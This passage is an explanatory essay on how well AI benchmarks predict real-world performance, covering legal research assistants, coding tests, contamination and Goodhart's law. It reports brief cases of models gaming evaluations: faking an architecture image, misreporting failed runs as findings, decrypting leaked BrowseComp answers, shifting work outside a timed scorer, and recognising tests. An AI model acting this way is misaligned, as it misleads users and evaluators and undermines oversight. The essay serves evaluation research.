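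Freiesleben would begin with a leading theory of human abilities, in which reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a sequence, judging a syllogism and planning several steps ahead. The theory also predicts that people who reason well tend to have good working memory, and that emotional intelligence is roughly independent of reasoning. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task and check that two independently made tests of the same task agree. They would then combine the task scores into a reasoning score and check whether, across many models, it is related to other abilities as the theory predicts. If it is not, they would have to revise either the tests or the theory.

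The network view avoids a difficulty with Borsboom's view, which requires showing that reasoning exists inside a model and causes its scores. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers, but not for reasoning as a whole. The network view is also easier to test on models than on people, because researchers can run a hundred more tests on a model without fatigue affecting the results.

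A theory of human minds may not fit language models. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that models can combine very high reasoning scores with very poor working memory, which the human theory would not predict. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. That is sensible for now, because so few of the 445 benchmarks had been properly validated, but a researcher who always blames the test could never discover that the theory is wrong.

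A law firm that plans to use a model for one purpose can follow Salaudeen and colleagues and test it for that purpose. The theory matters more to someone who wants to know how a general-purpose model will perform on too many tasks to test one by one. An ability score would help that person if it predicted performance on many tasks at once, and how well it could do so depends partly on how closely results on different tests correlate.

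### Correlations among benchmarks

AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. The research group Epoch AI compared model rankings on more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two tests from the same category put a random pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time, and two tests from different categories do so about 75% of the time.

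These figures are the best recent evidence in favour of benchmarks. A firm that can't find a good test of legal research can start with models that do well on other tests and expect to beat a random choice comfortably. But the figures also count against reading a mathematics score as a measure of mathematical ability in particular, since it predicts the ranking in coding nearly as well as the ranking on another mathematics test.

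Statisticians summarise such correlations with a common factor, a single number per model that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. How much it accounts for depends heavily on the tests. It was 90% for 19 models on five well-known benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). *CogBattery* (2026), which gave 54 models a range of cognitive tasks like those psychologists give people, reports 39%. Two tests can be nearly uncorrelated even when the common factor is large. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, though some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

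Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing models of very unequal ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch AI warns of a similar effect with models released years apart, which will rank in much the same order on almost any test. One of its own benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025. A firm choosing among this year's best models should expect less agreement.

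Model size can have the same effect as age. Researchers usually measure size by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In *CogBattery*, the common factor correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of that number, so a researcher who interprets the factor as general intelligence may largely be measuring model size.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, built a statistical model that separates a language model's size, abilities and benchmark scores. Factor analysis, which psychologists use on people, does not account for size. Methods that predict scores from size, which computer scientists prefer, ignore measurement error and so fit the quirks of particular benchmarks. In Kearns's model, size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence the scores, with room for error in each score. On results from a large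 public leaderboard, this removed the dominant factor that seemed to represent size and fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on unseen tests more accurately than the methods based on size. The approach still allows for bigger models being more able, but it also measures how models differ in other ways, which is more useful to someone choosing between two models of similar size.

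Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the common factor in benchmark scores. One deep ability might improve performance on everything, or developers might be separately improving many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, so they don't settle which explanation is right.

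Epoch AI found a hint of the second possibility. The common factor captured about half the variation in its data, and another factor, small and statistically borderline, set Anthropic's Claude models apart. They were better at operating a computer than their general level suggested, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and similar work, and the benefits apparently did not spread to everything else.

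The difference matters most for tasks that no developer had in mind, such as an unusual kind of legal research. A model should do well on such a task if its high scores come from one underlying ability, but the firm has little reason to expect that if developers raised each score separately.

### Questionnaires that agree with one another

Tests can also correlate because they share a format. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. The scores were related much as theory predicts. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47).

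The researchers then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white house-hunters, and advise people facing moral dilemmas. The questionnaires did not predict this behaviour. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so models with better scores tended to behave worse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with praise for their warmth and generosity, which can count against a woman applying for a senior job. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

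With so few models, all these correlations are imprecise. The 95% range for the 0.47 runs from about zero to 0.78, and the true uncertainty is larger because several of the models are closely related. The study also checked each questionnaire against only one kind of behaviour. Given these results, there is no reason to rely on these three questionnaires, though the study does not prove that such tests can never work.

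Writing new questionnaires for models may not close the gap between how they describe themselves and how they behave. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) introduced one, compared the models' answers with ratings of how they responded to other prompts, and still found a gap.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, asked four older models about product recommendations on Amazon and found that the answers generally met the usual criteria for validity, including predictive validity. However, the answers predicted another answer, about whether the model intended to shop at Amazon again. The method also gave each model its previous answers before the next question, so some of the consistency between answers may come from the model continuing a pattern.

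These results expose a risk in Freiesleben's approach. In a network made only of questionnaire scores, the scores can be perfectly consistent with one another without predicting behaviour. Freiesleben does require researchers to check that a score predicts the real-world skill it stands for, and these results show why that check is necessary. Jung and colleagues recommend tests that closely resemble real tasks but are still guided by theory, so that the tasks cover the main forms of sexism. For example, someone worried that a model will write sexist reference letters should have it write some and read them.

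## From the tested model to the system in use

A test in which a model writes reference letters still covers only the model. Most people use a model within a deployed system, which also includes the tools and instructions a company has added, the people who use the system and any checks on its output. A law firm's research assistant might combine a language model with a search engine for legal databases, a program that checks citations and a lawyer who reads each memo before a client does. Suppose the model answered 90% of a benchmark's legal questions correctly, and a separate study found that the lawyers catch 99% of invented citations. Multiplying the two error rates, 10% and 1%, suggests that only one memo in a thousand will be wrong.

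Both figures could be correct and the conclusion still far too optimistic. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, supposes that the search engine misses a binding precedent on 20% of requests, which would leave a serious gap in one memo in five. The benchmark would not reveal this, because its questions come with the relevant law attached, and the lawyers would not notice if they checked only the citations in front of them.

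Kane warned that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. In July 2026, Reynolds added that the links may not be joined at all. Different people usually produce the evidence about an AI system. A developer tests the model, a vendor tests the product, a customer tests its own staff, and someone later combines the results. Each study can be sound and still fail to establish what the next one assumes.

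### Five things that must match

Reynolds says one study can continue where another stopped only if five things match where they join: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If any of them differs, someone has to show that the difference is harmless. The worked example is an employment-law group in Ontario that wants memos on whether a termination clause in a contract is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed worker should have had.

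| | What the benchmark covers | What the firm needs to know about |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | The model, database search, instructions, citation checker and reviewing lawyer |
| Population | Questions written to a template, with the legal materials supplied | The firm's own requests on termination clauses and notice |
| Conditions | Fixed prompts and an automatic scorer | The firm's database and its instructions to reviewers |
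| Outcome | The answer matches the answer key | A serious defect remains in the final memo |
| Period | The day of the test | The next six months |

All five differ here, although "legal tasks" could describe both columns. The score might hold up on new questions like those in the test, but the firm's questions are different.

Versions of a model can perform differently even when they share a name, so a firm that buys one version can't simply use another's score. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra configured for lawyers scored higher on a legal benchmark than the general version, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

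Differences in conditions are easy to miss because they may barely change the average score. A search engine will sometimes return cases that look similar but are irrelevant to the request. Reynolds cites data from Zhang and colleagues (2026), who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, a model's average score changed by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average, some up and some down. Those individual changes matter to a lawyer who needs an answer for one client. Another condition is whether the model can detect that it is being tested, since this may change its behavior.

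Companies selling legal research tools reasoned that a tool that searches a trustworthy database would not hallucinate, meaning make false statements or cite sources that do not support them. They had no evidence that the database's reliability carried over to the tool's answers. One advertisement promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested such products and found that tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. More than 60% of answers from Thomson Reuters were incomplete. As Reynolds notes, these rates do not estimate how often a different firm's assistant will fail, and the products have had time to improve. Still, the rates give any buyer a reason to check for omissions, which a citation checker cannot find.

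The people who use a system are also part of what is being judged. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten, and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any source they liked. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

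| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right kind of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better on either question than people using their own sources. Some left out details the model needed, and some did not act on a correct suggestion. Neither standard medical questions nor simulated patients predicted these problems.

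The participants were imagining an illness, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more carefully or less. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be much better at getting missing details from users. The percentages should therefore not be applied to any current model. But the trial shows that a model can answer correctly about 95% of the time when tested alone and still not help the person using it, which a developer could discover only by testing it with users.

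### When everything matches and the prediction is still wrong

Suppose a firm tests two research assistants, A and B, on the same requests with the same reviewers, so that all five things match. In this invented example, 10% of A's drafts and 30% of B's contain a defect. The reviewers catch 60% of A's defects and 95% of B's, but the firm knows only the combined catch rate for the two systems.

If each system writes 1,000 drafts, A produces 100 defective ones and B produces 300. Reviewers catch 60 of A's and 285 of B's, which is 345 out of 400, or 86%. Applying that rate to both systems gives the wrong answer for each:

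| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a defect | 10% | 30% |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 60% | 95% |
| Final memos with a defect, as predicted from the pooled rate | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Final memos with a defect, in fact | 4.0% | 1.5% |

The firm would choose A, expecting about a third as many defective memos as from B, and would get well over twice as many.

If reviewers never introduce defects of their own, the quantity the firm wants is:

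$$P(\text{final defect} \mid \text{system}) = P(\text{draft defect} \mid \text{system}) \times P(\text{final defect} \mid \text{draft defect, system})$$

The pooled study does not supply the last term. It gives the chance that a defect survives review without regard to which system made it. The firm can safely use that figure if

$$P(\text{final defect} \mid \text{draft defect, system}) = P(\text{final defect} \mid \text{draft defect})$$

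This condition, called conditional independence, has the same form as Prentice's criterion for surrogate endpoints. It holds if, once you know a draft is defective, knowing which system wrote it does not help you predict whether the defect will survive. In the example the condition fails badly, because 40% of A's defects survive and only 5% of B's do.

Reynolds states the condition for benchmark scores and gives a plausible reason why it might fail. Systems with high scores may mostly make errors of omission, which reviewers can't see from the draft alone, while systems with low scores invent citations that any reviewer would catch. Reviewers may also trust fluent writing more. How much this matters depends on how much the systems' defect rates differ. Since B's drafts are defective three times as often as A's, A ends up worse only if its defects survive review more than three times as often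 as B's. If B's drafts had been defective thirty times as often, no plausible difference in reviewing would have made A worse.

The firm could avoid the mistake by recording which system produced each defect and what kind of defect it was. Those records probably existed before someone averaged them. If a vendor publishes only the 86%, a customer cannot recover those records.

### Code that passes its tests

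Software provides a measured example of how a test score can differ from a person's approval. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model changes the code to solve each problem, and the change counts as correct if it passes automated tests. Maintainers of such projects also care whether a change is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other parts of the program working.

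In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from five models and covered 95 of the 500 problems, and 265 of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time, so a refusal does not always mean that the code is bad. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their benchmark score.

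Some of the gap comes from the way METR ran the comparison. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after hearing the maintainer's objections. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. However, METR also asked maintainers to ignore whether a change came with its own tests, which favored the models. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were only four maintainers.

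The models also failed in different ways. In METR's sample, 61 of GPT-5's changes and 63 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's passed the tests. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality, so a pass did not indicate the same quality for both models. This is the same problem as with systems A and B, although here the difference was not known to be large enough to reverse a ranking.

METR's agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Claude Fable 5, released by Anthropic in June 2026, scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). When a model gets nearly everything right on a benchmark, a buyer can learn little from it about which of the best models to choose. Projecting the old gap forward would also be a mistake. METR found that acceptance had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When it left out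 GPT-5 and kept only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The software company Cognition has built the maintainers' concerns into a test, FrontierCode, in which models must solve difficult problems while meeting the standards of code in commercial use. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the test's hardest section, compared with 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. FrontierCode has harder problems as well as stricter standards, so Fable 5's drop from 95.5% to 29.3% does not measure how often it writes code that works but is unacceptable.

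By November 2026 developers were reporting results on FrontierCode 2.0. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task. That result helps a company choose between the two models, but not decide whether to let either one change the company's code without review.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI maintains an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. But its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) argued that benchmarks alone were a flawed way to anticipate when AI could do people's jobs. One of Epoch AI's researchers had tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them.

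By October the group had a larger set of tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks that the group gave to six models, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked the work against a list of requirements based on the standards Epoch AI applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

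Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it, so it would be wrong to conclude that these models could do 65% of the work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The write-up would have misled a reader who trusted it, however many other requirements it met.

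The tests may also understate what models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always make the models look unready, even while the models take over more of the job.

In November the group tested six models again, including newer versions of both leaders. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. Someone choosing by the index alone might therefore have picked the model that needed far more correction.

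The earlier versions had also been close on the index, but they tied on the work in October, and the large gap appeared only in November. With so few tasks, some of the 17-point gap may come from which tasks Epoch AI happened to choose. A combined score can easily hide differences that matter for a particular job. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering.

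GPT-6.2 Astra came out ahead on other collections of professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. They ranked Astra first overall, though they found it weak at software engineering. OpenAI reported that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, but the comparison was not quite like for like because Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113.

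The two models rank differently on different tests of "real work", so a buyer should look at the work that most resembles their own. For a law firm, that may be Harvey LAB-AA, another benchmark on which OpenAI reported results. A model has to find relevant facts in several documents and use them in a piece of legal work, and an invented citation reduces its score to zero on the main measure. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. This is a much better reason for an Ontario firm to try Astra than Epoch AI's results are for avoiding it. But each assignment comes with a detailed brief, and the score does not show whether the firm's lawyers would catch the remaining errors.

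### What benchmark scores do predict

Despite such gaps, rising scores over the past year meant a good deal for paid work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, videos and data analysis, worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's attempt at each project with a professional's, and the index is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

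In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. Benchmark scores also rose over the same period, and someone who took them as a sign that models were becoming more useful would have been right.

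But almost any two measures of AI have risen together, so it is more informative to compare models from about the same time:

| Model | FrontierCode, hardest section | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.7% | 6.3% |

The three models ranked in the same order on the coding benchmark as on the freelance projects, although many of those projects involve little or no programming. Three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence on its own. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also fit the pattern. Mantell and Stewart reported that they tied for first on Epoch AI's index in October, and according to Anthropic, each scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index.

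There are exceptions. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25%, behind much older systems. But large differences in scores do seem somewhat useful to a buyer who has no better information. METR, whose study is among the best evidence of a gap, says that people may still use benchmarks to compare models.

As with ImageNet, scores are much less useful for predicting how often a model will succeed. Fable 5 got 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, and no rule converts one figure into the other. Researchers had the same difficulty when they tried to save money by having AI models judge the freelance projects. The AI judges ranked the newer models correctly, but The Decoder reports that they scored Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high and GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. In one architecture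 project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model was flawed. A judge had to inspect the 3D file in the right software to notice this.

### Sampling one's own cases

A firm can estimate how often its memos will be wrong by counting the wrong ones in a test on past requests. Reynolds's design for the Ontario firm uses 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice, none of which the firm used when setting up the assistant. Before anyone sees the assistant's drafts, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite, so that the assistant's search results can't influence the standard. Other lawyers then review the drafts as they normally would, and scorers count the memos with serious defects before and after the review.

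The firm also sets its rule in advance. It will accept the assistant for one kind of request if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos have a serious defect, and if no final memo contains a citation that leads nowhere. It will reject the assistant if it can be equally confident that the rate is above 3%, or if such a citation remains. Anything else leaves the question open. To see what a bad search would do, the firm runs every request a second time with irrelevant cases near the top of the search results. Reynolds illustrates the method with invented results:

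| Requests | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound on the final rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Below 2.35% | Accept |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Below 3.11% | Open |
| Notice | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Above 5.90% | Reject |
| Notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Above 8.41% | Reject |

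On ordinary searches, drafts about notice were defective only 1.4 times as often as drafts about termination clauses, but after review they were defective 18 times as often. If the reviewers added no defects, they caught 97% of the defects in the termination memos and only 65% in the notice memos. A single catch rate for the whole firm would have been as misleading as the 86% was for systems A and B. Neither the developer's benchmark nor a quick look at the drafts would have shown this.

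The sample has to be fairly large even if every memo in it is sound. If 3% of all memos were defective, the firm would still have about a 5% chance of drawing 99 sound ones in a row, so it needs at least 99 flawless memos to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, it would need about 3,000, so a firm worried about a rare but ruinous error can't rely on sampling alone.

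This much work makes sense when errors have serious consequences and the decision depends on how often they occur. It also makes sense when people will check or interpret the output, since no test of the model includes those people. A firm that only wants to decide which three assistants to try first can use published scores. For modest uses, Reynolds suggests lighter checks: a small audit of closed files, a period in which the assistant runs alongside normal work without affecting it, and a log of incidents. A firm that relies on these lighter checks should give the assistant a narrower job.

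A successful sample would not show that the benchmark predicts defects in memos. The firm tested only one assistant, so the benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests and, as with the carpenter's identical rods, no correlation could be measured. Testing the benchmark's predictions would require running several different systems on the same requests. The sample also would not show that the model is good at legal reasoning in general. Reynolds calls this relation "replacement" because the local study replaces the argument from the benchmark without supporting it.

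The results also apply only to the cases the firm sampled. Accepting the assistant for termination clauses is no reason to use it for notice clauses, as the table shows, or in an office where different lawyers do the reviewing. Even for termination clauses, the firm has to check whether the assistant saves more time in drafting than the lawyers spend on review, and whether its clients' information is safe.

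Once the assistant is in use, the firm will collect complaints and corrections, but treating them as a continuing test can mislead it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with self-driving cars. California required companies to report how often their test cars disengaged from automated driving, but the companies chose their own roads and testing strategies, so a low rate could mean a better car or an easier route. Raw crash counts are also misleading because cars that drive more miles have more opportunities to crash.

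A law firm's log has the same weaknesses. Ten complaints about 1,000 memos would be a lower rate than three about 100, but the 1,000 might have been routine. The log also contains only the errors that someone noticed, and a missing precedent may go unnoticed for years. Complaints are a good way to discover a new kind of failure, but to estimate how common it is, the firm has to check a random sample of memos, including ones nobody complained about.

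The firm's evidence also becomes outdated whenever its supplier updates the model. The firm can keep its definition of a serious defect and its method of choosing requests, but it needs new drafts from the new version. If the supplier updates the model without telling anyone, the firm will not know that its 200 memos came from the previous version.

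## When the tested system has adapted to the test

No AI developer has seen the law firm's 200 past requests, which gives them one advantage over any public benchmark. Developers know which benchmarks their customers read, and that can shape a model before anyone tests it, whereas a patient's weight does not change when doctors agree on a cut-off. Test questions, or near copies of them, may end up in the model's training data. The developer may make choices that favour the tested skill over the one customers want. The model may also detect a test and behave differently during it.

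### Leaked answers

The best-documented case of leaked answers is SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems on which Claude Fable 5 scored 95.5%. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed those that seemed unfair. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of the automated tests reject correct code and that leading models had already seen some of the answers.

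To check the tests, OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

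OpenAI picked these problems because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even so, the 82 problems make up 16.4% of the 500. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. A model that solved everything except those 82 problems would score 83.6%. The best score in February was 80.9%, so better programming could raise it only a little. Fable 5 later scored 95.5%, which means it failed only about 22 problems and passed at least about 60 of the 82.

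A very capable model might pass some of these by guessing the missing details from the rest of the project's code, or by remembering them. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model mentioned in its written reasoning roughly which software release had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem over 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some problem descriptions or of the original human fixes word for word. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's ID to do this.

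OpenAI's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful progress in real software work. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall or how many points recall added to its score, and a model that remembers a fix might have been able to write it without having seen it.

A simplified calculation shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the questions and would get a share *q* of new ones right. Then

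$$\text{score} = m + (1-m)\,q$$

A model that has memorised a quarter of a test's answers and would get 60% of new questions right scores 70%, the same as a better model that has memorised nothing and would get 70% of new questions right. If both had memorised the same quarter, both scores would be too high, but the better model would still score higher. A leaked test can therefore still rank models that had similar exposure to it. If the scoring is sound, a model's score is also an upper limit on how well it would do on new questions of the same kind, so a low score still means it would do poorly on them.

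Flawed scoring on SWE-bench Verified made leaked answers more useful. A model that remembers the name of a required function can pass a problem that a better programmer would fail because they had never seen the name.

### Newer and private tests

The obvious remedy is to write new questions. In February OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI had found much less evidence of leaked answers in the new benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

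OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and two groups reviewed them separately. Researcher-supervised AI agents that could run the code judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

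This audit again found tests that rejected good code, but it also found tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Lax tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agents, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no others would score 70%. The best model scored ten points higher, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Those passes are very weak evidence of how well it programs.

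OpenAI now favours tests that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation, and in February it called for more private tests. One example is GDPval, in which professionals write tasks from their own fields and trained reviewers grade the results. Keeping questions private protects against leaks, but it prevents outsiders from checking them. OpenAI was able to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro partly because it could see the problems, tests and reference answers. A customer who sees only a score from a private test has to trust whoever wrote the test.

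Regularly replacing the questions has a different drawback, because a new set may be harder or easier than the last. When researchers recreated ImageNet with new images, scores fell, but the better models generally stayed ahead despite years of tuning to the old images. So public tests do not always lose their value for comparing models, and trying the models on new questions is a good way to find out whether a particular test has.

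Even when a question is new to a model, the model can find the published answer while working on it. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to the test have spread through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, which may appear in a model's search results. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it cuts off the internet and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution, so a model can't look up the answer but could still remember it from training.

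### Goodhart's law

A developer can also raise a score without the model seeing a test question. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. People now usually put Goodhart's law more simply, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This can happen because people select for high scores or because they act to raise them.

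Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases whichever scores highest on a benchmark. The versions' true accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Luck with the particular questions adds an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 2 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. On average, the highest of 20 values from a bell curve lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version will score about 85.3%. Its expected true accuracy is lower:

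$$80 + 5.3 \times \frac{2^2}{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 82.6$$

Skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so half of the winner's lead is luck. Psychologists make the same correction for luck when they move a very low IQ score towards 100. Selecting the top scorer was still sensible, because it gained the developer 2.6 points of real accuracy, but advertising the 85.3% would be a mistake. A test on new questions would correct that figure, provided the developer didn't use the test to choose again.

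New questions would not help if the winning version's advantage came from something the test always rewards. A version that is unusually good at eliminating wrong options will do well on every multiple-choice test of law, but may still disappoint a firm that needs memos.

In the causal form of Goodhart's law, someone raises the score by means other than improving the target property, as when the heart drugs suppressed premature beats but more patients died. Suppose a developer can spend a month on general legal training, which adds 3 points to both the benchmark score and the model's skill, or on drilling the model in the test's format, which adds 8 points to the score and 1 to the skill. If customers buy whichever model scores highest, the developer has a good reason to drill. The score may have predicted skill very well among earlier models, but their developers had not drilled them in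 the test's format.

An individual model can take the same kind of shortcut. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task to make a program run faster, with known weaknesses in its scoring. The model moved work outside the part of the program that the scorer timed and tuned its code to the scorer's examples. As a result, the measured speedup was larger than the one users would notice.

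Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a higher score came from adapting to the test, and scores can also rise for innocent reasons. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software through which models attempt SWE-bench Verified and raised the limits on how much text they could use. The scores of the models it retested rose significantly, although the models hadn't changed. The improvement is real only for customers who use similar software.

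After a developer has trained a model towards a test, a high score still shows that the model can do the tasks in the test. To judge its wider ability, a buyer needs results on related tasks that the developer did not target. If the training also improved those results, as good coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork, a high score is still roughly as good a sign of wider ability as it was before.

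### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test, which matters most when the test measures safety. Researchers can check for this ability in several ways, which don't always give the same result.

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real sessions and asked, in various ways, which were which. For a randomly chosen test and real session, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. However, the results depend partly on which model wrote the replies in the real sessions. This accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings, enough to change how the models ranked.

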